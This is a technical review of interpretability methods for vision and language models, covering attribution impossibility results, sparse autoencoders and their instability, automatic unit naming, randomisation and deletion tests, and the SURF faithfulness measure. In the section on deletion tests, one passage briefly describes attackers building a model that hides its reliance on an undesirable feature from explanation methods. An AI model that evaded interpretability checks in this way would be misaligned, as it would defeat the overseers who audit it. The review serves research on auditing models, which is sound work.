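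All of this requires replacing the classifier. Because the autoencoder rebuilds the activations imperfectly, *FaCT* explains the network with the autoencoder in place, not the original B-cos network. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues describe its ImageNet accuracy as competitive. They also report that its concepts highlighted more consistent things than those of earlier methods, and that people found them easier to interpret. But names such as "wheel" are still human guesses, and a figure such as 4.3% has a clear meaning only if the logit's zero point has one, which again depends on the training objective.

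Contributions that add up are often misread, because a concept with a contribution of zero may still be lowering the score. In the example above, the unit with the weights (1, 0) receives (3, 4) and outputs 1.8. The first input contributes 1.8 and the second exactly 0, but setting the second input to 0 raises the output to 3, because the input then points in the same direction as the weights. The contributions are exact for the original input, but the weights used to compute them change when the input does.

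### A comparison of two kinds of mammogram classifier

*Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) also examines whether training a network on images and text makes it more interpretable than training it on images alone. Its method labels a network's units automatically using Mammo-CLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on mammograms (breast X-rays) paired with radiology reports. Mammo-CLIP scores how well each of 763 phrases fits each probe image. Of these phrases, 369 concern mammography, such as "eggshell calcification", and 394 don't, such as "goblet". The method then records how strongly each unit of the network responds to every image, and labels the unit with the phrase whose scores best match this pattern.

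Other researchers reproduced some of the key results and then applied the method to a ResNet101 classifier trained on mammograms without any text. Its units matched the phrases less well than the units of Mammo-CLIP's image encoder did, and more of their labels were unrelated to mammography. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on images may give clinicians less interpretable explanations.

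This conclusion is doubtful because the comparison isn't fair. Mammo-CLIP's image and text encoders were trained to align with each other, so the phrase scores come from the same network that does well in the test. The ResNet might detect the same calcifications but respond to slightly different sets of images, or spread the information over many units, and either would lower its result. The researchers also didn't check how accurately the ResNet classified the probe images.

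The original experiments have a similar problem. Salahuddin and colleagues found many more mammography concepts in Mammo-CLIP's image encoder than in one trained on ImageNet photographs, but they used a different model to label each network. They labelled Mammo-CLIP's encoder with Mammo-CLIP itself, and labelled the ImageNet encoder by combining it with a text encoder for biomedical language. They describe no training that matched the ImageNet encoder to the text encoder, and without it, the similarity between a picture and a phrase would mean very little.

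An experiment in their appendix shows how much depends on these choices. When they labeled both networks using the general version of CLIP, with ImageNet photographs as probe images, the result reversed. The network trained on ImageNet now appeared to have learned more everyday concepts and more *mammography* concepts than the network trained on mammograms. The probe images included no mammograms, so the method can't have been measuring knowledge of mammography in that case.

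The labels of individual units also need care. The five best phrases for one unit all contained the word "calcification", and the images that activated it most showed calcifications. But one of the phrases was "stable calcification", which a radiologist can only judge by comparing images taken at different times. Another unit matched "peri-implant fluid", which isn't visible on mammograms at all. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the match depends almost entirely on the keyword.

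A fairer test would leave out the text encoder. One of the datasets includes annotations for findings such as masses and calcifications. For each finding, one could train the same kind of linear classifier on each network's activations and compare their accuracy on new mammograms. If the network trained without text did equally well, the difference in labels would only show that this network fits Mammo-CLIP's vocabulary less well.

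### What no additive attribution can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can be no better than guessing at predicting how changing a feature will affect the score. People usually read attributions as such predictions, expecting that increasing a feature with a positive contribution will raise the score.

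The family has two defining properties. A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ for the features of an input $x$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of baseline inputs $X$:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the same attribution it would get from its own function alone. Both properties sound desirable, and two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have them.

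A feature can have the same attribution in two models that respond differently to small changes in it. Suppose each model has a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 10. Model A outputs half of its input, so its output rises from 0 to 5. Model B's output rises from 0 to 7 as the input goes from 0 to 8, then falls by 1 for every further unit, so it is also 5 at an input of 10. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in output from the baseline, which is 5 for both models. But a slightly larger input raises the output of A and lowers that of B. Attributions can also differ between models that respond to small changes in the same way. If a third model matches A around 10 but outputs 4 at the baseline, its attribution is 1 instead of 5.

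The general theorem requires that features can vary around the input, that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the model comes from a class rich enough to contain functions with bends, like B. Neural networks with ReLUs easily meet the last condition because they are made of straight pieces. Under these conditions, no rule for reading the attributions can reliably tell whether the model is rising or falling, or whether a feature matters locally.

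This is a worst-case result. For any such rule, some model in the class will make it fail, but that doesn't show that the explanation of a particular network is wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined averages over random polynomials and ran experiments on eight standard datasets, and found that these methods can fail there too. A plain gradient, 0.5 for A and −1 for B, does better on this kind of question because it gives the right direction for very small changes. TCAV relies on gradients, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either. For larger changes, the simplest solution is to run the model on the changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly.

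*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes assigning scores to groups of features instead. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 only if two features are both present. Each feature alone leads to an output of 0, so no pair of separate scores can add up correctly in all cases, but a score of 1 for the pair describes the model perfectly.

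Restricting the model also avoids the problem. If we know a model is a straight line, an attribution of 5 over a distance of 10 means a slope of 0.5 everywhere, which rules out B. A weaker restriction is enough for some questions. If a model can never fall as a feature rises, a positive attribution can't occur alongside a downward slope. The theorem doesn't cover these restricted models because its proof needs models that can bend in either direction.

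A concept bottleneck model with a linear head is additive only in its last step, where a concept's weight gives its exact effect on the score, whatever the other concepts are. The network that computes the concepts from the pixels is as flexible as any other, so this guarantee doesn't extend to changes in the image. BagNet comes closer because it adds up the scores of small windows, so a change in one corner of the image can't alter what another corner contributes. But within each window it is still an ordinary network, and it can't recognise anything that depends on how distant parts of the image fit together.

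## Can methods that discover their own concepts escape these limits?

An explanation built from a fixed list of concepts can't include a hospital tag if nobody put it on the list. Discovery methods start without a list, so they might find a pattern for the tag in the activations even if nobody suspected it. But every such method needs a rule for what counts as a pattern, and that rule limits what the method can find.

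### From clusters to sparse autoencoders

Clustering uses the simplest rule for finding concepts. K-means places a fixed number of centres among the activations and assigns each image crop to the nearest one, so a crop of a red striped cushion belongs to a single cluster even though it shows several concepts. Matrix factorisation, which CRAFT uses, instead describes each crop as a sum of concepts, but its non-negative version doesn't run directly on standard vision transformers.

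Sparse autoencoders also describe activations as sums, but they draw on a much larger dictionary and use only a small part of it at a time. An autoencoder receives one list of activations $a$ at a time, which belongs to one patch of an image or, in a language model, to one token (a word or part of a word). The encoder turns this list into unit activations $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the list from them:

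$$z = g(W^\top a + b), \qquad \hat a = Dz + c .$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction in the network's activation space, and $z_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the sum. The columns together are the dictionary. Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\sum_a \lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z),$$

where $R$ penalises activity, usually by adding up the unit activations.

The function $g$ differs between designs. Suppose four units have raw scores of 5, 3, 1 and −2. A ReLU encoder outputs (5, 3, 1, 0) and relies on the penalty to keep most scores below zero. A TopK encoder keeps only the $k$ largest scores, so with $k = 2$ it outputs (5, 3, 0, 0) and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU encoder learns a threshold for each unit. If all the thresholds were 4, it would output (5, 0, 0, 0).

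Sparse autoencoders can still use many concepts at once. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained ReLU autoencoders with 6,144 units on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled photographs. At one layer, 552 units were active on the average patch, which is too many concepts for anyone to read as an explanation, and the reconstruction still missed about 10% of the variance.

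The loss also contains no term for meaning. In the earlier example of yellow-bellied birds that always have black crowns, suppose the network represents the two concepts as perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. Two separate units or a single unit pointing halfway between the directions would reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the two units would have a total activity of 2, and the single unit only $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.4$. The penalty is therefore lower for the merged unit, even though the network distinguishes the concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that, without additional assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate features that always occur together.

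### The shapes an encoder can detect

The choice of encoder adds assumptions of its own. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe the encoder as a projection. It computes raw scores $v$ and then moves to the nearest point in an allowed set $S$:

$$g(v) = \arg\min_{\pi \in S} \lVert \pi - v \rVert^2 .$$

For ReLU, $S$ contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, it contains only those with at most $k$ non-zero entries. JumpReLU combines ReLU with a second projection that switches each unit on or off.

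The allowed set determines where in activation space a unit can be active. A ReLU unit is active wherever $w_i \cdot a + b_i > 0$, which is one side of a hyperplane. JumpReLU only shifts the hyperplane. Either kind of unit can respond to one concept alone only if a hyperplane separates that concept from all the others. Suppose a network represents brightness along a single direction, with dark patches at 1, medium ones at 2 and bright ones at 3. A single threshold can isolate the dark patches or the bright ones, but a unit that is active on the medium patches must also be active on the dark or bright ones.

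A TopK unit also has to outrank other units to activate. Ignoring the constants $b$, doubling all the activations doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. The unit can therefore distinguish angles but not distances from the origin, so it can't isolate medium brightness either. TopK also allows the same number of active units, $k$, for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same dimension. Language models seem to represent "truth" along one direction but the days of the week on a circle in a plane, so one value of $k$ is unlikely to suit both.

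To relax these assumptions, Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE. Each unit has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and the encoder compares distances to the prototypes:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}\big(-\beta \lVert a - w_1\rVert^2, \; -\beta\lVert a - w_2\rVert^2, \; \dots\big).$$

Sparsemax projects its input onto the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. With two units and $\beta = 1$, squared distances of 0.2 and 0.8 give activations of 0.8 and 0.2. If the second squared distance rises to 1.5, the activations become 1 and 0. The number of active units can therefore vary between inputs, and a unit can respond to a limited region around its prototype, such as medium brightness.

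| Encoder | Where a unit can be active | What the concepts must be like |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat cut | A flat cut separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Wedges that spread out from the origin | Separate by angle, all with the same dimension |
| SpaDE | Regions defined by distance to prototypes | Separate by distance |

### How the encoders performed

Hindupur and colleagues first tested the encoders on clusters of points in a plane, each standing for a concept. They used the F1 score to measure how well a unit matched a cluster. The score is 1 if the unit is active on every point in the cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on a cluster that a flat cut could isolate, but never above 0.5 on one that no flat cut could isolate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. TopK did fairly poorly on both, so its more flexible regions didn't help much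 here.

The next test varied the dimension of the concepts, using five clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. A TopK autoencoder explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension, so the 6-dimensional cluster needed a $k$ of about 8 and the 126-dimensional one a $k$ above 126. The other three designs reached 80% for nearly all the clusters, because they could use more units for the higher-dimensional ones.

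These clusters had exactly the properties SpaDE was designed for, so the test on photographs was more interesting. Hindupur and colleagues trained all four designs on DINOv2's activations for Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. SpaDE had the units that matched the classes best, with perfect scores for tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), French horn and gas pump. In the other designs, many units for different classes were active together, while in SpaDE this happened only for certain pairs. SpaDE also had units for fins, snouts and church windows.

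The test on photographs is limited, though. Each autoencoder had only 200 units to describe 768 activations, while autoencoders normally have several times more units than activations. The scores also treat the ten class labels as the concepts, so a unit that responded only to grass would get a low score.

SpaDE replaces one set of assumptions with another. Its concepts have to be far enough apart, and Hindupur and colleagues warn that its units can become too specialised. They studied only concepts that exclude each other. A patch can be red, striped and part of a cushion at once, but because SpaDE's activations add up to 1, increasing one means reducing others. For the same reason, at least one unit is active on every patch, including patches unlike any prototype.

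All four designs also process each patch separately. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) proves that shuffling the patches of an image leaves the training loss unchanged. The loss therefore does not favour one unit that covers a whole lawn over several that each cover scattered pieces of it. But neighbouring patches in real images are related. A patch's neighbours explained more of its activations than the same number of random patches from the same photograph.

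Their alternative splits each patch's code into a smooth part, which should resemble the neighbours' codes, and a local part for edges and small objects. It recovered known concepts better than standard autoencoders in 288 of 300 synthetic settings, but this is less impressive because the images came from the same smooth-plus-local model that the method assumes. On DINOv2, its units matched concepts and image regions better, but it reconstructed fine detail less well.

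### Concepts that curve

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that some concepts form shapes in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. When the researchers varied the weekday in a sentence and plotted the activations, the days formed a loop. Colours, temperatures and years also formed smooth curves or surfaces. Moving the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's outputs gradually, so these shapes affect what the model does.

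An autoencoder could represent the loop with a few units whose combined activations give the position of any day. It could also use a separate unit for each day, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. They call the case in between dilution, where many overlapping units are active for each point and no small group covers the whole shape.

On artificial data with 48 known shapes, a TopK autoencoder came closest to the compact solution when about four units were active at a time. It broke the shapes up when fewer units were active and diluted them when more were. Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of autoencoder on Llama and kept only those that explained over 85% of the variance. These needed many more units to reconstruct a shape than the shape had dimensions. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders used some units that responded to the last digit, and so were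 active for every tenth year, and others that carried information about the decade.

The model represents years as positions on a curve, but someone who examined one of these units might report that the model has a concept for "years ending in 7", because the unit responds to such years. A good reconstruction preserves the curve, but no single unit reveals it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of examples and ask when units can pick out exactly that set. A single ReLU unit can do so only if a rubber band stretched around the concept's activations would not overlap one stretched around all other activations. A group of units that must all be active at once can match more concepts, because each unit can exclude a different part of the surroundings. The group can match a concept if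 no other activations lie inside that concept's band.

In a bull's-eye, several units can together isolate the centre. But no group of active units can isolate the ring around it, because any band that encloses the ring also encloses the centre. Isolating the ring also requires some other unit to be inactive.

These results concern the best possible units, and training may not find them. In the experiments, combining units often helped. For a cluster surrounded by others, the F1 score rose from 0.405 with one ReLU unit to 0.887 with seven. For tench in Imagenette, using a newer version of DINO, it rose from 0.446 with one unit to 0.768 with five. But for 12 of the 15 concepts in photographs and restaurant reviews, the best match overall was a single TopK unit. The units competing with it already limit where it can be active, so its region can be quite complicated.

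### Another run, another dictionary

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. They paired up the units of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two TopK autoencoders with about 33,000 units shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 units shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's units appeared in none of the other eight.

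*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results from 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a unit reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the units reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions.

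Unstable units had less effect on GPT-2's predictions than stable ones. Even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable units, the predictions changed only slightly. The individual directions rarely recurred across runs, but the unstable units of different runs lay in similar subspaces.

An artificial example suggests why runs differ. Gerasimov and colleagues gave 80 concepts their own directions and placed another 20 in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost every time, but units for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because the crowded plane can be divided in many ways and each run divided it differently. The same could happen with a loop of weekdays, which one run might divide between Tuesday and Wednesday and another in the middle of Wednesday. Bhalla and colleagues also propose this explanation, although neither paper proves that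 it accounts for most of the instability in real models.

The results depend on other settings too:

- **Sparsity rule.** On GPT-2, only 0.3% of units were unstable in a ReLU autoencoder with 62 active units per token, compared with 9.8% in a TopK autoencoder with 64. But the ReLU version explained 83% of the variance and the TopK version 89%.
- **Dictionary size.** Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs in larger dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), larger dictionaries contained some new units and others similar to those in smaller dictionaries. A second autoencoder could also split a unit's direction into more basic parts. The paper calls the choice of size subjective.
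- **Amount of data.** According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a good reconstruction takes much less data than reproducible units do. More data doesn't always produce stability, though. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability stayed near zero at every amount of data tested when 256 units could be active at once.
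- **Choice of data.** The experiments in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that small changes to a dataset can alter the dictionary considerably. Older dictionary-learning methods were more stable but reconstructed the activations less well.

To make dictionaries more stable, *Archetypal SAE* requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations. The paper reported much more stable dictionaries, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that the runs it compared started from identical directions. When they used random starts on a language model, the dictionaries of two archetypal runs were about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, on a scale where 0 means identical directions. Two ordinary TopK runs were 0.17 apart.

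For someone who wants to edit a model, the more relevant question is whether matching units have the same effect. Li tested this on DINOv2 and on SigLIP, a vision model trained on images and text. He removed a unit's contribution at one layer, ran the later layers, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the output. He then did the same with the matching unit from another run, which gave a change $\delta'$, and computed

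$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} .$$

A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an autoencoder with random directions, so the agreement isn't due to chance.

Two units can have the same direction but different effects, because they can respond to different patches. At the layer where Li removed them, the corresponding error is $1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is that of the activations across patches, and $r$ is the ratio of the activations' overall sizes. With identical directions and equal sizes ($c = r = 1$), a $\rho$ of 0.8 gives an error of 0.4, above the limit. Predicting the result from this error was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the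 main test images, so researchers can check many pairs without running the later layers.

### Names bring a vocabulary back

A discovered unit has only a number and a direction until somebody names it. Because there are thousands of units, researchers usually have a language model write a description of each one from examples that activate it. To score the description, a model uses it to predict which new examples will activate the unit. Paulo and Belrose tested each description on 100 passages that activated the unit and 100 that didn't, and the average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

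The describing model can use any words it knows, but those words must be able to express what the unit detects. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and looked for units that represent the first letter of a word. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that was active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these units matched their letter. The unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to detect something like a "b" near the start of a word. Even that doesn't describe it well, since a rule written for the unit scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

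Such mistakes are easy to miss in tests with equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Most units are rarely active in ordinary text, so even a small error rate on inactive passages can produce more false alarms than correct predictions. The same problem occurs with rare concepts in images.

A high score also doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the autoencoders' units could still get high scores. This is probably because even a random network responds differently to different words. A description such as "the word *often*" can then be accurate about when a unit is active, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. Far fewer units reappeared between runs on the random network than on the trained one, so stability did distinguish the two.

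But an unstable unit can still have an accurate name. One unit in Paulo and Belrose's study responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but the closest unit in the other run had an unrelated description. Only the first run had found this clear pattern.

For vision models, names often come from image annotations or from a model such as CLIP, and both have the problems described earlier. Li planned to check whether matching units kept the same name across runs, but the object annotations named too few units to tell. Some units may also respond to concepts people have no word for, and the describing model will still produce a phrase, usually the nearest familiar one.

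### A source of hypotheses

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can accept all of this and still find them useful. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), state this position in their title: *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. On this view, a unit doesn't have to reappear in every run or have exactly the right name, because it is only a suggestion that researchers will test by experiment.

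There is some evidence that methods that discover their own concepts can escape these limits. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses an autoencoder to search for specific kinds of text on which one language model does better than another. Bhalla and colleagues grouped Llama's units by how often they were active together and found a group they hadn't been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Li's experiment shows that intervening on a discovered unit can have a reproducible effect, at least in some settings.

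However, the experiments can be misleading, because removing a unit tests the effect of its direction without testing whether its name is accurate. If deleting the "b" unit damages a spelling task, the unit matters for spelling, but the result doesn't show whether it represents "starts with b" or "has a b near the start". Distinguishing the two requires changing the input, for instance by comparing "bean" with "getBean", or by editing the picture in the case of an image classifier.

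A failed experiment is even harder to interpret. If ten overlapping units carry the information about weekdays, removing one may change almost nothing, even though the model relies on that information. Bhalla and colleagues argue that strengthening a single unit can also fail because it pushes the activations off the curve, into a region the model doesn't normally use. Intervening on groups of units might avoid both problems, but groups found from activity patterns are unreliable when units overlap.

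The proposal also doesn't help prove that a concept is absent. A dictionary in which a third of the units appear in only one of nine runs can't serve as a complete list of a model's features. Some researchers had hoped autoencoders would provide such a list, so that one could check, for example, that a model will never lie. The X-ray classifier may use hospital tags even if no unit responds to them. A safer test is to add a tag to some images and see whether the diagnosis changes.

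## How can we tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Adding a hospital tag to an X-ray tests one hypothesis about a classifier. But an explanation usually combines several weighted concepts, and we want to know how well the whole explanation matches the model. Researchers can randomise the model and see whether the explanation changes, delete whatever the explanation ranks as important, or try to compute the model's output from the explanation alone. Only the last test follows directly from the formal definition of faithfulness.

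### Computing the output from the explanation

The definition given earlier compares the model with a surrogate, a function that computes an output from the explanation. It adds up the distance between their outputs over every possible input. Researchers can't compute this sum, so they average the distance over a set of test images. An average of zero means that the surrogate matches the model on these images, though it may not match on others.

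An explanation's score depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. If the explanation is the input photograph and the surrogate is the model itself, the error is zero, but nobody has learned anything. The problem also occurs in less extreme forms. Meaningless concepts can score well with a trained surrogate, because a trained head can recover the right classes from random mixtures of activations.

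Kumar and Ahuja therefore want the surrogate to be as simple as possible. They think of it as the mental arithmetic a reader does to get from the explanation to the prediction. They also require the surrogate to use every part of the explanation, including the importance assigned to each concept. They want the distance to cover all classes, not just the predicted one.

Two earlier measures fail these standards. The completeness score from the paper that introduced ConceptSHAP uses a small trained network to rebuild the activations from the concept scores. The measure from the ICE paper rebuilds them with ICE's own formula. Neither uses the importances. Suppose a head computes $3a_1 + a_2$, and an explanation lists the two activations as concepts, giving $a_1$ an importance of 1 and $a_2$ an importance of 9. The rebuilt activations are exact, so the error is zero under ICE's measure, even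 though the explanation gives the higher importance to the activation with the smaller weight.

Kumar and Ahuja also consider rebuilding too complex, but this objection is weaker when the rebuilding is linear. If $c_k$ is the score of concept $k$, $v_k$ its direction and $w$ the weights of a class, then

$$w\cdot\sum_k c_k v_k = \sum_k c_k\,(w\cdot v_k),$$

which is just a weighted sum of concept scores. The trouble is that the weights $w\cdot v_k$ aren't the importances that the reader sees.

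### Randomising the model

Randomisation tests for explanations became popular after Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, asked whether attribution maps depend on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map hardly changes in either test, it can't explain what the model has learned.

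Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two failing methods barely changed when the weights were random, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using any model. An outline of a bird can look like a convincing explanation of "bird" even if it has nothing to do with the classifier.

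For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how one compared the maps. Randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the attributions almost immediately, but people could still make out the bird, because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values and so keeps the input image visible in the map. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining models of the Earth system, checks for this by comparing explanations with the model's input as well as with explanations of randomised models.

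A method can also fail the check because of the task rather than a flaw in the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is often the only thing in the picture, so a trained network and a random one may both yield a map of the digit, which may well be correct for the trained network. They therefore built tasks where they knew what the map should show. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed because it highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

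Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the opposite problem, that useless maps can pass these checks. Maps of pure noise score very well because the noise for the original model is unrelated to the noise for the randomised one. But good maps should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If a network's lower layers ignore the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above can't make the network respond to it, so a faithful map will leave the lake dark before and after. In a ResNet, whose skip connections carry activations past some layers, randomising one layer left many logits close to their old values.

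So the check can expose a method whose explanations don't depend on the model, but it can't rank the methods that pass. Researchers still use it widely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it as a measure of fidelity, another word for faithfulness. *REPEAT* (2024) uses a version that takes less computation and compares the complexity of explanations for trained and random models.

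Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a similar idea to concept discovery. They trained autoencoders on language models but kept part of each one random. Some had random dictionary directions, and others had random encoder directions, which largely determine when a unit is active. In a less strict version, the dictionary directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Overall, the partly random autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones on tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and of editing the model (0.73 against 0.72).

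High scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's real features. However, the softer version is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that starting point. For comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space of one of the models typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

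### Deleting what the explanation ranks highest

A deletion test removes the supposedly most important pixels or concepts first and records how quickly the class score falls. A steep fall counts as evidence that the explanation is faithful. An insertion test starts with a blank image and adds the most important parts first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) combines the two by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve.

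Kumar and Ahuja reject such tests because it is unclear how to delete a concept cleanly. Blacking out a raven's wings, for example, still leaves black wings in the picture. In activation space, deleting one concept can damage another. Suppose the directions for "tree" and "snow" have a cosine similarity of 0.6. If we remove the "tree" direction from the activations of a picture that contains only snow, its snow score falls by 36%. The values that replace deleted pixels can also change how methods rank, as they did for six attribution methods in an earlier comparison described in *Back to the Baseline* (2025).

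Their other objection is that the altered input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. A ResNet may label a photograph a crossword puzzle when many of its patches are blacked out, so a drop in the score for "bird" doesn't show that the deleted patches contained evidence for birds. The same can happen inside the network, where setting a concept to zero may produce activations that no photograph would. Kumar and Ahuja also mention attackers who exploited this problem by building a model that relied on an undesirable feature for ordinary inputs but behaved differently on the unnatural inputs that explanation methods generate. As a result, the explanations didn't reveal the feature.

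According to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), a method called ROAR retrains the model after deleting parts of the images, so that images with deletions are no longer unlike the ones it was trained on. But the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class, since a bird-shaped hole suggests that the picture showed a bird. A later method, ROAD, fills the holes with plausible values instead of retraining the model.

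Most papers on concept discovery have invented their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. ACE, which clusters image segments, replaces a concept's pixels with grey. MCD, which allows a concept to span several directions, fills those pixels in with plausible content. CRAFT sets the concept's score to zero and rebuilds the activations. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a similar situation for attribution methods. One measure it lists checks whether the contributions add up to the output, which some methods guarantee by construction.

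Kumar and Ahuja do not include deletion tests in their evaluation. This seems reasonable for a benchmark, but only a test that changes something can separate causes from correlations. The tree formula for the snow model looks fairly good when we compare outputs, but editing a tree out of one picture would show that the formula is unfaithful.

### SURF: a surrogate that only adds

Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness or SURF, uses a weighted sum. If $c_{i,k}(x)$ is the score of concept $k$ in the explanation of class $i$, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance, the surrogate's logit is

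$$\hat\ell_i(x) = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k}(x),$$

apart from a constant. There is nothing to train. The model's own head has the same form, because one can split the weights $w_i$ of a class into a direction and a length:

$$\ell_i = w_i\cdot a = \lVert w_i\rVert \left(\frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i\rVert}\cdot a\right).$$

The direction acts as a concept and the length as its importance.

SURF measures the distance between the surrogate and the model in two ways. With $N$ test images, $C$ classes, model probabilities $p_i$ and surrogate probabilities $\hat p_i$, the errors are

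$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_i \big|\ell_i - \hat\ell_i\big|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_x\sum_i \big|p_i-\hat p_i\big| .$$

The probability error is the share of probability one would have to move between classes to correct the surrogate's answer. It ranges from 0 to 1.

Consider the made-up logits from the beginning: 9 for "bedroom", 7 for "hotel room" and 4 for "living room". Each of these three surrogates makes a different mistake:

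| Surrogate's mistake | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps "hotel room" and "living room" | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| Makes every logit six times too small | 5.6 | 0.41 |
| Adds 10 to every logit | 10.0 | 0 |

All three still choose "bedroom", so checking only the top class would miss every mistake. Kumar and Ahuja report both errors because each has a weakness. Mistakes about unlikely classes barely change the probability error. The logit error averages over all logits, so it gives the predicted class little weight, and it also penalises the shift in the last row even though softmax cancels it.

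### Testing the measures themselves

Testing a faithfulness measure requires explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Kumar and Ahuja took a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 kinds of object and built three explanations of its last layer. The perfect one has a single concept per class, with its direction and importance taken from the head's weights. The partly random one keeps these directions but has importances drawn at random between 0 and 1. The fully random one has random directions too. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) had already used perfect and random explanations to test measures of how robust explanations are.

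A good measure should give the perfect explanation a perfect score and the others progressively worse scores. The table shows how often each measure's surrogate predicted the same class as the model, followed by the probability error.

| Explanation | ConceptSHAP's measure | ICE's measure | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0%, 0.865 | 100%, 0 | 100%, 0 |
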